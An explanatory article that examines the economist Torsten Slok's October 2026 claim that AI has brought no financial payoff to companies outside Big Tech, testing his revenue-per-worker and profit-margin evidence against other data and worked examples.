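# Torsten Slok's claim that AI has brought no financial payoff outside Big Tech

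## What Slok said and how his claim developed

On October 24, 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the American investment firm Apollo Global Management, published a note saying that companies outside the technology industry have gained nothing financially from artificial intelligence. The note, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, is part of the Daily Spark, a series of brief commentaries with charts that Slok writes for investors. The note's first sentence contains the phrase "zero financial payoff", and within two days news sites in the United States and Europe had put that phrase, or some version of it, in their headlines.

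The claim matters because so much money is at stake. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that AI investment had been propping up American growth for more than a year. The usual case for continuing to invest is that ordinary companies will eventually earn more by using the technology.

### The two groups and the evidence

Slok's main comparison splits the S&P 500 in two. The S&P 500 is a stock index of about 500 large American companies that gives the most weight to those with the highest market value. If the shares of a company worth $3 trillion fall 10 percent, ten companies worth $30 billion each would have to double in value to make up the loss (Sohn, 2026, *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker*). In October 2026 the index fell about 1 percent, but a portfolio split equally among its companies would have gained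 about 5 percent.

Investors call seven of these companies the Magnificent Seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. Slok calls the rest of the index the S&P 493. Bloomberg's *AI ‘Fatigue’ Leaves Investors Focused on S&P’s Other 493 Stocks* (2026) used the same division to describe investors who had tired of the AI trade and were moving money into the "other" 493.

This split only roughly separates technology from everything else. Amazon is a retailer as well as a computing company, Tesla makes cars, and the S&P 493 includes technology companies such as Oracle, Broadcom and Palantir. So when Slok writes "outside of tech", his company data cover the S&P 500 outside these seven companies. The mismatch probably doesn't make his argument look stronger than it is. Any technology companies in the S&P 493 that are profiting from the AI boom raise that group's figures, so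 if the group is still flat, its banks, hospitals and manufacturers have done slightly worse than the total suggests. The index also leaves out private companies and small ones, which are a large part of what most people mean by "corporate America".

Slok compared the Magnificent Seven with the S&P 493 on inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margin. Revenue per worker is sales divided by the number of employees, and profit margin is profit as a share of sales. Operating margin counts profit before interest and tax, while net margin counts it after both. Slok used net margins in a comparison he published in the summer. Lichtenberg reports that in the October note, both measures rise for the Magnificent Seven and are flat for the S&P 493.

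Slok then turned to national data, citing the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's estimate of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital do not explain. The bank adjusts the estimate for how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines. He saw no lift from AI in this measure either.

Slok's last piece of evidence is token spending, which is what customers pay for AI when the supplier charges by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. A token is about three-quarters of a word, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). Slok wrote that data from the payments company Ramp show venture-backed companies spending more and more on tokens.

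Slok drew several conclusions from this, each building on the one before. He said AI has had no effect on the bottom line of mainstream companies, so they are pulling back and have begun to treat tokens as "a cost center that weighs on margins" instead of a source of growth. They do not need the latest model and will not pay for it. As long as token spending and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) stay within a small part of the economy, he argued, AI's macroeconomic effects will be "very limited". He also said models are turning into a commodity, and asked whether mainstream companies can convert "increasingly cheap intelligence" into higher revenue and margins, given that he sees intelligence in business as mostly judgment. TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) and Colliander's *Toppekonomen* (2026), published on the Swedish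 business site Realtid, both report his closing line, that the S&P 493 and not the Magnificent Seven will decide how the AI story ends.

The weakest step in Slok's argument is the one from flat margins to "pulling back". The margins are for companies in the S&P 500, the spending figures are for Ramp's customers, and the "therefore" connecting them is Slok's own interpretation of why companies behave as they do. That interpretation is plausible, since three months earlier O'Brien had found workplaces whose AI bills were rising without a matching rise in productivity and that were looking for something cheaper.

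In the conditional, Slok states only what follows if heavy use stays confined, and he does not predict that it will. The conditional must also refer to the effects of *using* AI, because building it and investing in it already have sizeable effects. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs estimates that gains in AI-related share prices added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of American consumer spending over the past year.

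Whether the condition still holds is disputed. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, sees clearer signs that AI's impact is spreading beyond tech. He finds that among American industries other than manufacturing, those where more firms regularly use AI now tend to have slower employment growth and higher unemployment. This is a correlation, and something else may be weakening the same industries. The finding is also compatible with what Slok wrote, since a firm can use AI every day and spend very little on tokens.

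### Three claims that the headlines merged

"Zero financial payoff" can mean at least three things:

- The totals for the S&P 493 show no gain.
- AI has caused no gain in the S&P 493, whatever the totals show.
- No company in the S&P 493 has gained from AI.

AI could have paid off at the S&P 493 even if their profit margins stayed flat. Suppose ten companies of equal size each keep 10 cents of every dollar of sales. AI adds one cent at all ten in a year when higher wages take one cent away. The group's margin is flat, but it would have fallen without AI. To rule this out, Slok would need an estimate of how the S&P 493 would have done without AI, which he can't get from a chart of what happened. We also can't learn what using AI does for a company from the rise at the Magnificent Seven, since several of the seven sell it.

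The third claim is even further away. Suppose AI adds two cents at three of the same ten companies, while three others lose two cents because they paid for tools their staff barely use. The group still keeps 10 cents on the dollar, even though three companies have done very well.

Slok's evidence supports the first claim, and the phrase "no signs" in his title goes no further than that. His opening sentence makes the second, stronger claim that the technology "has delivered zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". He did not make the third claim, since the sentence is about corporate America as a whole and his evidence includes no count of companies.

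Most of the headlines did make a claim about the number of companies. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) repeated a TechCrunch headline about "most companies", while Moore (2026), in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*, wrote "many". These claims may well be true, but establishing them takes evidence from individual firms. Colliander mentions two examples. In a KPMG analysis, half of the companies scaling up AI could not show any return, and in a report by the consultancy BCG Platinion, only 4 percent of Nordic companies said that their AI investments had brought a significant return. Both results are discouraging, but if half of KPMG's companies could show no return, the other half presumably could show some, which counts against reading "zero" as a statement about every company.

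The flat totals are still decent evidence against a large, general payoff so far, but weak evidence against a small one or one that a minority of companies have captured. A gain large enough to matter for the profits of 493 big companies would normally show in their combined margins, unless something else had offset it.

### From "maybe" to "zero"

Slok used to be more hopeful. DeLong (2025), in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, quotes Slok's note "Productivity Gains Are Coming", which cited a Census survey in which 9 percent of firms reported using AI. Slok argued that the rising trend made higher productivity more likely "over the coming quarters". By July 2025 he thought the stock market was in an AI bubble larger than the internet bubble 25 years earlier, though he still thought investors should own some AI shares (Fortune, 2025).

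In 2026 Slok turned to the missing payoff in his notes. On February 14, Fortune (2026) reported, he wrote that AI was absent from the data on employment, productivity and inflation, and from the margins and earnings forecasts of the S&P 493. He said there might be a J-curve, in which measured productivity stagnates or dips at first and rises once firms have reorganized around a new technology, but added, "Maybe not." At the end of June he gave reasons why the gains could take a long time, including regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing work processes. Fortune (2026) reported that he still thought the gains might come eventually, and The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond..."* reported that he foresaw a "painful repricing" of AI stocks if the gains took five years instead of five months. In August, according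 to Colliander, he added that the risks to the economy and the stock market grow the longer the S&P 493 goes without a return.

In both February and October, Slok saw no sign of AI in the profit margins of the S&P 493 or in productivity. His claim grew stronger mostly in its wording. "Not showing up in the data" became "zero", and a question about timing became a doubt about whether the gains will come at all, which he supported with the argument about judgment. Eight more months without a visible gain are evidence against a quick payoff, but much weaker evidence against a J-curve that lasts several years.

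The claim about spending rests on newer material that Slok published in several notes during October. Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* dealt with total factor productivity. Apollo's *Slowing Token Spend Shows Compute Demand Isn’t Unlimited* treated slower growth in token spending as a hint that demand for computing may exist only when computing is effectively free. Apollo's *Circularity in AI Shows Up in Token Spending Too* used the Ramp data to argue that the startups buying the most AI pay for it with investors' money rather than earnings. The October 24 note combines these points with the comparison of the two groups, so it reads as a broader verdict than any of the earlier notes.

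### What Apollo does and what it stands to gain

Apollo is an asset manager, which means it invests other people's money for a fee. It manages roughly $1 trillion, according to TechSpot. According to Apollo's website, where the note appeared, the firm lends to companies, finances pools of assets, buys whole companies through private equity funds, and invests in real estate, infrastructure and the energy transition. It also has a retirement services business, Athene. With this range of businesses, Apollo has several partly conflicting interests in how AI turns out.

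Apollo's most direct interest concerns the note's readers. It publishes the Daily Spark for financial advisers, among others, on the same site where it presents its investment products. An adviser who comes to see the S&P 500 as a bet on seven expensive companies has a reason to move clients' money out of listed shares and into the private credit and private equity that Apollo sells. This gives Apollo an incentive to be pessimistic about the stock market's AI winners.

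Building data centers takes a great deal of borrowed money. Lenders earn interest and fees for as long as construction continues, but they lose money if the tenants have fewer customers than they expected. A firm that already holds such loans would therefore prefer confidence in AI, while a firm that has yet to make them can profit from doubt, because lenders can charge more when markets are nervous.

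Through its private equity funds, Apollo is in effect an AI customer. The companies those funds own would be worth more if AI raised their margins, and buyers would pay more for them if they expected that to happen soon, so this part of Apollo's business benefits from optimism about AI. The companies would also benefit from cheaper tokens, and Slok's description of a mainstream business that refuses to pay for the latest model helps anyone negotiating a lower price.

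Athene is exposed through interest rates and credit. Hatzius attributes part of this year's rise in long-term interest rates to "AI-linked borrowing". Higher rates let a retirement business earn more on new investments but lower the market value of the bonds it already holds.

This shows the direction in which each interest might push Apollo, but not how strongly. The balance depends on how much Apollo has lent to or invested in data centers, chips and AI companies, and on what terms, which a list of business lines does not show. Even so, dismissing the note on these grounds would be a mistake, because most of its data come from outside Apollo. Slok's margin figures come from Bloomberg and Macrobond, as Fortune (2026) noted in July, the productivity estimate from the San Francisco Fed, and the spending data from Ramp. Apollo's interests could more easily have influenced the choice of charts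 and the use of "zero" where the title has "no signs".

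## Revenue per worker in the two groups of companies

Slok's October chart shows inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at the Magnificent Seven rising from about $550,000 in 2022 to almost $800,000 in 2026, a gain of about 45 percent. At the S&P 493, it stays near $550,000 from 2019 onward. Kedrosky (2026), in *Nine Charts on the AI Boom*, describes the same split and attributes the climb at the largest technology companies to "a combination of layoffs and AI use". Revenue per worker can't distinguish between these two causes, because it rises both when a company cuts staff and keeps its customers and when its staff sell more because they use AI.

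### What goes into the ratio

The formula is short:

revenue per worker = (sales ÷ price index) ÷ number of employees

The price index starts at 1 in a base year and rises with inflation. If it reaches 1.25, sales of $1 million are worth $800,000 in base-year dollars.

Whether real revenue per worker rises or falls can depend on the price index used to adjust for inflation. Suppose a company's sales per worker have risen 20 percent since 2019 while consumer prices have risen 25 percent. Adjusted for consumer prices, its revenue per worker has fallen by 4 percent. If prices in the company's own industry rose only 15 percent, adjusting for those prices gives a 4 percent gain. The industry index comes closer to measuring the quantity each worker sells, while the consumer index measures what the revenue would buy.

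Headcounts are less precise than sales figures. American listed companies generally publish them once a year, as of a single date, while sales accumulate over the whole year. A quarterly ratio therefore has to divide new sales by an old headcount or an estimated one. Companies also count employees differently. Amazon includes part-time staff, while Apple reports full-time equivalents. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered* that two businesses with the same number of employees can use quite different amounts of labor if one relies on part-timers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids this problem in its productivity figures by measuring labor in hours.

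Nordqvist gives an example of how revenue per worker can rise while the work stays the same. A company with sales of $10 million and 100 employees has revenue of $100,000 per worker. If it goes down to 80 employees and sales hold, the figure rises 25 percent to $125,000. Those 20 people may have had too little to do, or they may have been the company's cleaners, who now clean the same floors for a contractor that the company pays instead.

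Price increases can have a similar effect. If the company keeps its 100 employees, raises its prices by 10 percent and loses no customers, revenue per worker rises to $110,000. One company's price increase barely changes a general price index, so nearly all of the added revenue still counts as real growth after adjusting for inflation.

Revenue per worker can also stay flat when AI saves a company money. An insurer that uses AI to spend less on outside lawyers has the same sales and staff as before, so its profit rises but its revenue per worker doesn't change. The flat line for the S&P 493 is therefore evidence that AI hasn't raised sales or replaced employees on a large scale, but weaker evidence that it hasn't saved these companies money.

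### How much of the group is Amazon

There are two ways to calculate revenue per worker for a group of companies. For example, a group might contain a retailer with 150 employees and $60 million in revenue, or $400,000 per worker, and a chip designer with 10 employees and $20 million in revenue, or $2 million per worker. A pooled ratio divides the group's total revenue by its total number of employees, which gives $500,000 per worker. Averaging the two companies' ratios gives $1.2 million.

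If the retailer lets 50 people go and its sales stay the same, the pooled ratio rises 45 percent, to $727,000, while the average rises only 8 percent. If the chip designer doubles its sales instead, the pooled ratio rises 25 percent and the average 83 percent. If the retailer instead opens more stores and grows to 250 employees and $100 million of sales, still $400,000 per employee, the pooled ratio falls to about $460,000, although neither company's own ratio has changed.

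Amazon is the retailer in this story. The seven companies' annual reports for fiscal 2024 (for Nvidia, the year to January 2025) give these figures, before any adjustment for inflation:

| Company | Sales, $ billion | Employees | Sales per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 638 | 1,556,000 | $410,000 |
| Apple | 391 | 164,000 | $2.4 million |
| Alphabet | 350 | 183,000 | $1.9 million |
| Microsoft | 245 | 228,000 | $1.1 million |
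| Meta | 165 | 74,000 | $2.2 million |
| Nvidia | 131 | 36,000 | $3.6 million |
| Tesla | 98 | 126,000 | $780,000 |
| All seven, pooled | about 2,020 | 2,367,000 | $850,000 |

Amazon employs about two-thirds of the group's workers but brings in just under a third of its sales. Without Amazon, pooled revenue per worker would be $1.7 million. The average of the seven companies' individual ratios is about $1.8 million, more than twice the pooled figure for all seven. Slok's "almost $800,000" is far too low to be that average, even in an earlier year's dollars, so his chart probably shows a pooled ratio or something close to one.

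Nvidia would dominate a simple average of the seven companies' revenue per worker. FS Insight's *Why I Think Revenue Per Employee Is Going to Become Wall Street’s Hottest Metric* (2025) found the chipmaker far ahead of the other six on this measure and noted that it had the fewest employees. Dividing the group's total revenue by its total workforce gives Nvidia's small headcount little weight, but its sales still matter. They grew from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $131 billion in the year to January 2025, which added about $44,000 per worker for the whole group, roughly a quarter of the group's rise over those two years. Much of that money came from other members of the group buying chips for their data centers. Their purchases don't reduce their own revenue, so the group's total goes up when one member buys from another.

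The starting year matters at least as much. The same arithmetic gives about $716,000 per worker for 2019 and $685,000 for 2022. Amazon nearly doubled its workforce over those three years, from 798,000 to 1.54 million, much like the retailer that opened more stores. Adjusted for consumer price inflation, the pooled figure fell by about a sixth between 2019 and 2022, and in 2024 it was still slightly below its 2019 level. So the 45 percent gain is measured from a low point at the end of a hiring boom. The seven's gain would be much smaller if measured from 2019, the year from which Slok describes the S&P 493 as flat.

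Duprey, in *Are the AI Boom's Benefits a Big Tech Monopoly?*, also partly attributes Big Tech's rise in revenue per worker to staff cuts. Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet reduced their headcounts after the hiring of 2020 to 2022 while their sales kept growing. AI may have made some of those cuts possible, but companies that have overhired can usually shrink without it.

### The $270,000 figure from June

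Duprey's article covers an earlier chart, which Slok published on June 8 in Apollo's *Still Waiting for AI to Trickle Down* (2026). Its figures are very different from those in the October chart. Revenue per employee is about $270,000 at the Magnificent Seven and $195,000 at the S&P 493. It is $122,000 at companies in the Russell 2000, an index of smaller listed companies.

The $270,000 can't be an annual figure. Amazon has the lowest ratio of the seven, and it sold about $410,000 per employee in 2024. An average, weighted or not, can't be lower than the lowest number in it. The June chart probably uses quarterly sales. Multiplied by four, the figures become $1.08 million for the seven and $780,000 for the S&P 493.

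These are still 35 to 42 percent above the October levels, but inflation could account for most of the difference. American consumer prices have risen by roughly a third since 2017, so the two charts are roughly compatible if the June figures are in current dollars and October's are in dollars of about 2017.

Their growth rates match less closely. The June series shows the seven up 20 percent since the start of 2023, while the October series shows them up about 45 percent since 2022. If the June series isn't adjusted for inflation, it should have risen faster than October's. Seasonal sales may explain part of the difference. Amazon and Apple sell most in the last three months of the year, so a line that starts with holiday sales and ends with spring sales will understate growth. Apollo smooths the June data with a 60-day moving average, which replaces each point with the mean of the previous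 60 days, but that is too short to remove a yearly pattern. The discrepancy makes the size of the seven's gain much less certain than its direction.

The June chart also showed that revenue per employee in the Russell 2000 had dropped 14 percent since the start of 2023. Slok linked the weakness of smaller companies to interest rates, which hurt those with poor credit most, so the decline is weak evidence for or against a financial payoff from AI.

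### Winners picked after the race

Wall Street began calling these companies the Magnificent Seven in 2023, when their shares were leading the market. A chart that follows the group from an earlier date therefore tracks companies chosen with hindsight. Even if revenue per worker at 500 companies changed purely by luck, picking out seven of the biggest winners afterward would give a group whose revenue per worker had risen, while the other 493 would look flat or slightly worse.

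Fixing the groups in advance would avoid this problem. The seven most valuable companies in the S&P 500 at the end of 2019 included Berkshire Hathaway and JPMorgan Chase but not Nvidia, and Tesla didn't join the index until December 2020. But five of today's seven were already on that list, so hindsight can't explain the whole gap. Hindsight matters most for Nvidia, whose inclusion adds a lot to the rise in revenue per worker.

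A better test of Slok's claim would sort companies by how much they used AI at the start and then compare them. One of his two groups, the S&P 493, includes both heavy users of AI and companies that hardly use it.

Companies "outside tech" are yet another group. Of the Magnificent Seven, only Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia are in the index's information technology sector. Alphabet and Meta are in communication services, and Amazon and Tesla are in consumer discretionary, which also includes hotels and clothing stores. A chart of the S&P 500 outside the technology sector would therefore include four of the Magnificent Seven and leave out Broadcom, Micron and Oracle, which are in the S&P 493.

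Slok moves between the two definitions. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026), a note on profit margins published on August 9, begins with the S&P 493 and then turns to the individual sectors of the index "outside tech". A sector breakdown of revenue per worker would be more informative than the single line for the S&P 493, as long as Amazon and Tesla were taken out of their sector first.

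Suppliers in the S&P 493 may be doing well enough to raise the group's revenue per worker noticeably. Trading Lessons' *The Other Seven* lists Micron, Applied Materials, Intel and AMD among the chip companies whose shares had beaten Nvidia's in 2026. Share prices don't measure sales, but they suggest that AI money is reaching companies well beyond the seven. If such suppliers made up 5 percent of the S&P 493's sales and their revenue per worker grew 10 percent a year, they would add half a percentage point a year to the group's growth. For the group to stay flat, revenue per worker at the other companies would have to fall by about half a percent a year.

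### A New York Fed analysis finds growth

On October 15, nine days before Slok's note, Jeremy Pearce, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, published an analysis called "Revenue per Worker Is Up: Are Firms Getting a Larger Share?" According to Nordqvist, it covers listed American companies in manufacturing and services, excluding finance, real estate and some other sectors where measurement is difficult. Pearce adjusts sales for price changes in each industry. Real revenue per worker grew 0.7 percent a year from 2010 to 2019 and 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025.

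That is hard to reconcile with a flat line for the S&P 493. Growth of 2.2 percent a year compounds to about 14 percent over six years, which would raise $550,000 to about $627,000, an increase that would be easy to see on Slok's chart.

Pearce's companies include the Magnificent Seven, which may have produced all the growth. Slok's chart shows the seven's revenue per worker rising from $550,000 to $800,000 in four years, or about 9.8 percent a year. In a pooled ratio, each group's growth counts in proportion to its share of sales. If revenue per worker didn't grow at the other companies, the seven would need about 22 percent of sales (2.2 ÷ 9.8) to produce Pearce's 2.2 percent.

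Their real share is much lower, about 12 percent, since the seven had sales of about $2 trillion in 2024 and the whole S&P 500 had very roughly $16.5 trillion. Their share of Pearce's sample could be somewhat higher, because the sample excludes banks and insurers, or somewhat lower, because it includes companies outside the S&P 500. At 12 percent, the seven contribute 1.2 of the 2.2 percentage points of growth. To supply the rest, the other companies would have to grow by about 1.2 percent a year, which is faster than the 0.7 percent all companies managed in the 2010s.

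In a more generous version, the seven need to account only for the acceleration. If everyone else had kept growing at 0.7 percent a year, the seven would need a share of about 16 percent, which is not so far from 12. But this still wrongly assumes that they grew 9.8 percent a year throughout Pearce's period, which starts in 2019. Slok's rise runs from 2022 to 2026, and the pooled figure for the seven fell between 2019 and 2022. The June chart weakens the explanation further. A 20 percent gain in just under three and a half years is about 5.5 percent a year, and at that pace the seven would need 40 percent of all sales to produce 2.2 percent on their own.

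The seven could also raise the total by employing a larger share of the workforce, since they sell more per worker than most companies. But if their share of all employees in the sample rose from 5 to 8 percent, and each of their workers sold one and a half times as much as a worker elsewhere, that would add only about 0.2 points a year. All of these calculations assume a pooled ratio, which is total revenue divided by total workers. If Pearce gives every company equal weight instead, seven companies can hardly affect the result.

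So the seven alone probably don't explain Pearce's growth, but a somewhat larger set of companies might. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found a pickup in national productivity data after 2022 that was larger than the pre-pandemic one but spread less evenly across industries. If the same is true of listed companies, a few industries could be growing quickly while most are close to flat.

The disagreement with Slok may also come from differences in calculation. His S&P 493 include banks, whose revenue moves with interest rates, while Pearce leaves banks out. Pearce's industry price indexes can also turn a small decline into a small gain, as in the example of the company with 20 percent more sales per worker. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to run Pearce's method on the S&P 493 or Slok's method on Pearce's companies. Until then, "flat since 2019" is a weaker finding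 than it looks on the chart, and Slok's "zero" depends heavily on it.

Pearce's result isn't evidence that AI has paid off, either. The period of faster growth, 2019 to 2025, began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and included a pandemic and the worst inflation in four decades. A single growth rate for the whole period doesn't show whether growth in revenue per worker sped up before or after companies began using generative AI.

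Pearce also found that profit margins widened. The gross margin, which is the share of sales left after the direct costs of production, rose from about 34 percent in 2019 to 37 percent in 2025. The operating margin rose from roughly 16 to 18 percent. Slok describes net margins for the S&P 493 as flat, but Pearce's figures include the seven companies excluded from that group and give more weight to companies with higher sales.

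With that weighting, the combined margin can rise even if no company's margin does. Suppose a group of companies with a 30 percent operating margin goes from 8 to 12 percent of all sales, while all other companies stay at a 15 percent margin. The combined margin rises from 16.2 to 16.8 percent, which would be nearly a third of the increase Pearce found. He also found that companies that spent more on research relative to sales tended to have larger margin gains afterwards. Heavy research spending is typical of technology and drug companies, so this pattern fits a boom among the makers of new technology at least as well as one among its users. Nordqvist notes that the analysis does not show whether the extra margin is a return on investment or a windfall.

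## Profit margins and who receives the gains from AI

Slok's main evidence that AI hasn't paid off outside Big Tech is profit margins. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the Magnificent Seven's margin rose from around 15 percent to 25 percent, while the S&P 493's stayed around 10 percent, according to *Top economist says AI just hasn’t delivered on the productivity hype* (Rogelberg, 2026). These levels are typical of net margins. Operating margins run several points higher, as Pearce's figure of 18 percent for listed companies suggests.

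The series starts just after a bad year for the seven. In 2022 Meta's profit fell by about 40 percent, and Amazon made a loss, mostly because its stake in the electric-truck maker Rivian had collapsed in value. The seven companies' annual reports give these combined net margins:

| Fiscal year | All seven | Without Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 22% | 22% |
| 2022 | 17% | 17% |
| 2024 | 24% | 22% |

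The seven companies' profit margin rose about two percentage points from 2021 to 2024, and nearly all of that gain came from Nvidia, which makes the chips. The other six companies' margins were back to where they had been before ChatGPT came out. These six were early and heavy users of AI, so if using it raised margins quickly, theirs should have been among the first to rise. But they were also spending enormous sums on data centers, which may have hidden a gain.

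Part of the more recent rise doesn't come from selling or using AI. Net margin includes gains on investments, even unsold ones. FactSet, a financial data company, first put the S&P 500's net margin for the second quarter of 2026 at 15.7 percent, or 14.4 percent without Alphabet, which had recorded large valuation gains. By August 7, its estimate for the quarter had reached 16.9 percent. First Trust's *Factoid* (2026) puts the margin at 15.0 percent without the unrealized gains at two companies. Operating margin excludes such gains, so it is the better measure for Slok's purpose.

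### Margins by sector

In his note of August 9, Slok described profit margins in the index's sectors outside tech as "flat, cyclical or worse". Health care margins had halved since 2015. Margins remained near 6 percent in consumer staples (food, drink and household goods) and near 8 percent in consumer discretionary. Energy and materials companies had lost most of their gains from 2022 and 2023, and real estate margins were roughly flat. The only real improvements looked to him like an ordinary cyclical recovery.

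Health care is the most dramatic case but probably the least informative, because its margins began falling in 2015, too early for the decline to be used to judge generative AI. Some of the decline also comes from a change in the mix of companies. Insurers and drug distributors, which keep only a few cents of each dollar of revenue, have grown much faster than drug makers. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2025) supports at least the direction of the change, putting the sector's net margin at 7.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025, against a five-year average of 9.3 percent.

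Elsewhere FactSet's figures look better than Slok's summary. These are net margins for the sectors that improved most or nearly most in each quarter:

| Sector | Quarter | Net margin | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrials | Q4 2025 | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Information technology | Q1 2026 | 29.1% | 25.4% |
| Communication services | Q2 2026 | 28.0% | 15.2% |

The figure for industrials comes from Butters (2026), *S&P 500 Reporting Highest Net Profit Margin in More Than 15 Years*. Boeing probably accounts for most of it, though it could look like a payoff from AI outside tech. Boeing went from a loss of nearly $4 billion to a profit of about $8 billion over that year, largely by selling a navigation-software business. The jump in communication services comes mainly from Alphabet and its investment gains.

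Margins were rising in four of eleven sectors in both the third and fourth quarters of 2025, five in the first quarter of 2026 and seven in the second. This increase is harder to attribute to a single company and is a mild sign that the improvement is spreading, though sector margins can rise for many reasons.

FactSet and Slok also disagree about the level of profit margins. FactSet puts the net margin for the whole index at 14.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026, where Slok's series ends. The Magnificent Seven make roughly 12 percent of the index's sales, so if the S&P 493 earned 10 percent, the seven would have needed a margin of about 50 percent, twice what Slok shows. Averaging over four quarters, as Slok may have done, explains some of the gap. Different definitions probably explain another part, since FactSet generally counts earnings the way most analysts do, which for many companies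 means leaving out one-off costs. The line "around 10 percent" for the S&P 493 shouldn't be taken as a precise measurement of what these companies earn.

### The third quarter of 2026

The newest figures don't fit the description "flat" well. FactSet reports that the S&P 500's net margin in the third quarter was the second-highest in more than 15 years, which puts it below the second quarter of 2026 and above the first quarter's 14.8 percent. *Third-Quarter Earnings Are Going Well—Unless You’re Big Tech* (Laidley, 2026) reports that profits also grew faster at the S&P 493 than at the Magnificent Seven, for the first time in years.

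Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Why strong headline earnings growth needs a closer look* that the S&P 493 had earnings growth of 27.7 percent in mid-October, five days before Slok's note. This is a blended rate, which combines reported results with estimates for companies that have not yet reported. For the group's margin to stay flat, its sales would also have had to grow 27.7 percent, and the combined sales of 493 big companies almost never grow that much in a year. If sales grew 10 percent, a margin of 10 percent would have risen to 11.6 percent.

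Very little of this is evidence that ordinary companies have gained from using AI. Micron, a memory-chip maker and one of the AI suppliers in the S&P 493, made more than ten times as much quarterly profit as a year earlier. Ten companies accounted for two-thirds of the S&P 500's profit growth, according to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis cited by 정 (2026) in *美 S&P500 기업 3분기 순이익 전년보다 30% 증가 전망*. They include Nvidia, Micron and Broadcom, which sell AI hardware, and Exxon Mobil and Chevron, which benefited when the war between the United States and Iran raised oil prices. Profits at the other 490 or so companies grew about 10 percent. With sales growth of 7 percent, that would raise a 10 percent profit margin to 10.3 percent.

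The S&P 493's margin is probably no longer flat, but the reasons don't undermine Slok's underlying point. In August he said that the AI boom was showing up in the margins of companies that sell AI but not of those that buy it. That describes the data better than his split between seven companies and the other 493, because both groups include sellers.

The sellers' margins are a poor measure of what AI is worth to the buyers. Suppose a hospital chain pays $10 million for an AI system that costs the supplier $4 million to provide. The supplier earns $6 million whether the system saves the hospitals $30 million or nothing. The $10 million is revenue for the supplier and a cost for the hospitals, so a rush to buy AI widens the gap between sellers' and buyers' margins before anyone knows whether the purchases were sensible. Over several years, the sellers' profits do give some indication of AI's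 value to buyers, since customers who get nothing from it eventually stop paying.

### How large a payoff the index would show

A hypothetical company has sales of 100 and costs of 90, including 30 in wages, so its margin is 10 percent. AI saves it 3 percent of the wage bill, or 0.9, and costs 0.4, for a net saving of 0.5. Competitors are doing the same, and half of the saving goes to customers through lower prices.

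- Sales fall by 0.25 to 99.75.
- Costs fall by 0.5 to 89.5.
- Profit rises by 0.25 to 10.25.
- The margin is 10.25 ÷ 99.75, or about 10.3 percent.

This company made an excellent purchase, spending 0.4 and getting back 0.9. If every company in the S&P 493 did equally well, their combined pre-tax profits would rise by roughly $36 billion a year (0.25 percent of about $14.5 trillion in sales), but the line on Slok's chart would still be near 10 percent.

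Other costs often move margins by more than this. If the company imports goods worth 5 and a new 10 percent tariff applies to them, it pays 0.5 more, which uses up the entire net saving. According to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026), oil cost 45 percent more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If a company spends 2 on energy and that bill rises by 15 percent, it pays 0.3 more, which exceeds the 0.25 it kept from AI. If its debts equal 30 percent of sales, each percentage point added to its average interest rate also costs 0.3. Higher interest lowers only the net margin, while tariffs and energy costs lower the operating margin too.

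A company that passes all its higher costs on to customers will still report a lower margin. If costs rise from 90 to 95 and sales from 100 to 105, profit stays at 10, but the margin drops from 10 to 9.5 percent. After several years of inflation and tariffs, a company with a flat margin might have improved a fair amount or not at all.

The margin data are themselves noisy. In late April, with many companies still to report, Butters put the index's net margin for the first quarter of 2026 at 13.4 percent. FactSet later put it at 14.8 percent, a revision about five times as large as the effect of AI in the example.

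Comparing companies that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't would remove most of the shared shocks, since both groups pay the same tariffs and oil prices, but an effect this small would still be hard to detect. Suppose each company's margin moves by about 3 percentage points a year for reasons specific to that company. Chance would then typically produce a gap of 0.27 points between the average margins of 250 heavy users and 250 light users, which is about the size of the gain in the example. If the savings and AI costs were both five times as large, the example company's margin would reach 11.4 percent, and the gain would be easy to detect in either kind of data.

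### Customers and competitors

In the example, customers received as much as the owners did. Where competition is intense, customers may receive nearly all of the gain, because a company that keeps its savings loses business to one that cuts its prices. Many of the S&P 493's customers are other companies, so a price cut at a trucking firm first lowers costs at a supermarket chain. The gain can pass through several companies this way before it reaches a household.

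AI could even lower the S&P 493's margins by strengthening competitors outside the index. For example, a new, privately owned insurer that runs on AI might charge 5 percent less than the established ones. If they match its prices before they have cut any costs, their sales fall from 100 to 95, their profit from 10 to 5, and their margin from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. AI has then greatly benefited policyholders and the new insurer's owners, but a chart of the S&P 493's margins shows only a steep fall. Nobody knows how common this is. Startups tend to need years to take a noticeable share of an industry like insurance, so it probably explains little of the flat line so far.

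Brad DeLong, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, in effect answered Slok five months before the October note. DeLong (2026) argued in *CROSSPOST* that AI will mainly raise consumer surplus, the difference between what people are willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. He expects huge investment, tiny measured gains in GDP and no large productivity boom from using AI.

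He argues that the big platforms already have dominant positions and spend on AI largely to defend them. A search company that adds a chatbot to keep its users from leaving gets no new revenue from it. If the chatbot saves a user an hour that she would have paid $20 to avoid, she is $20 better off, but that gain doesn't appear in any company's sales or in GDP.

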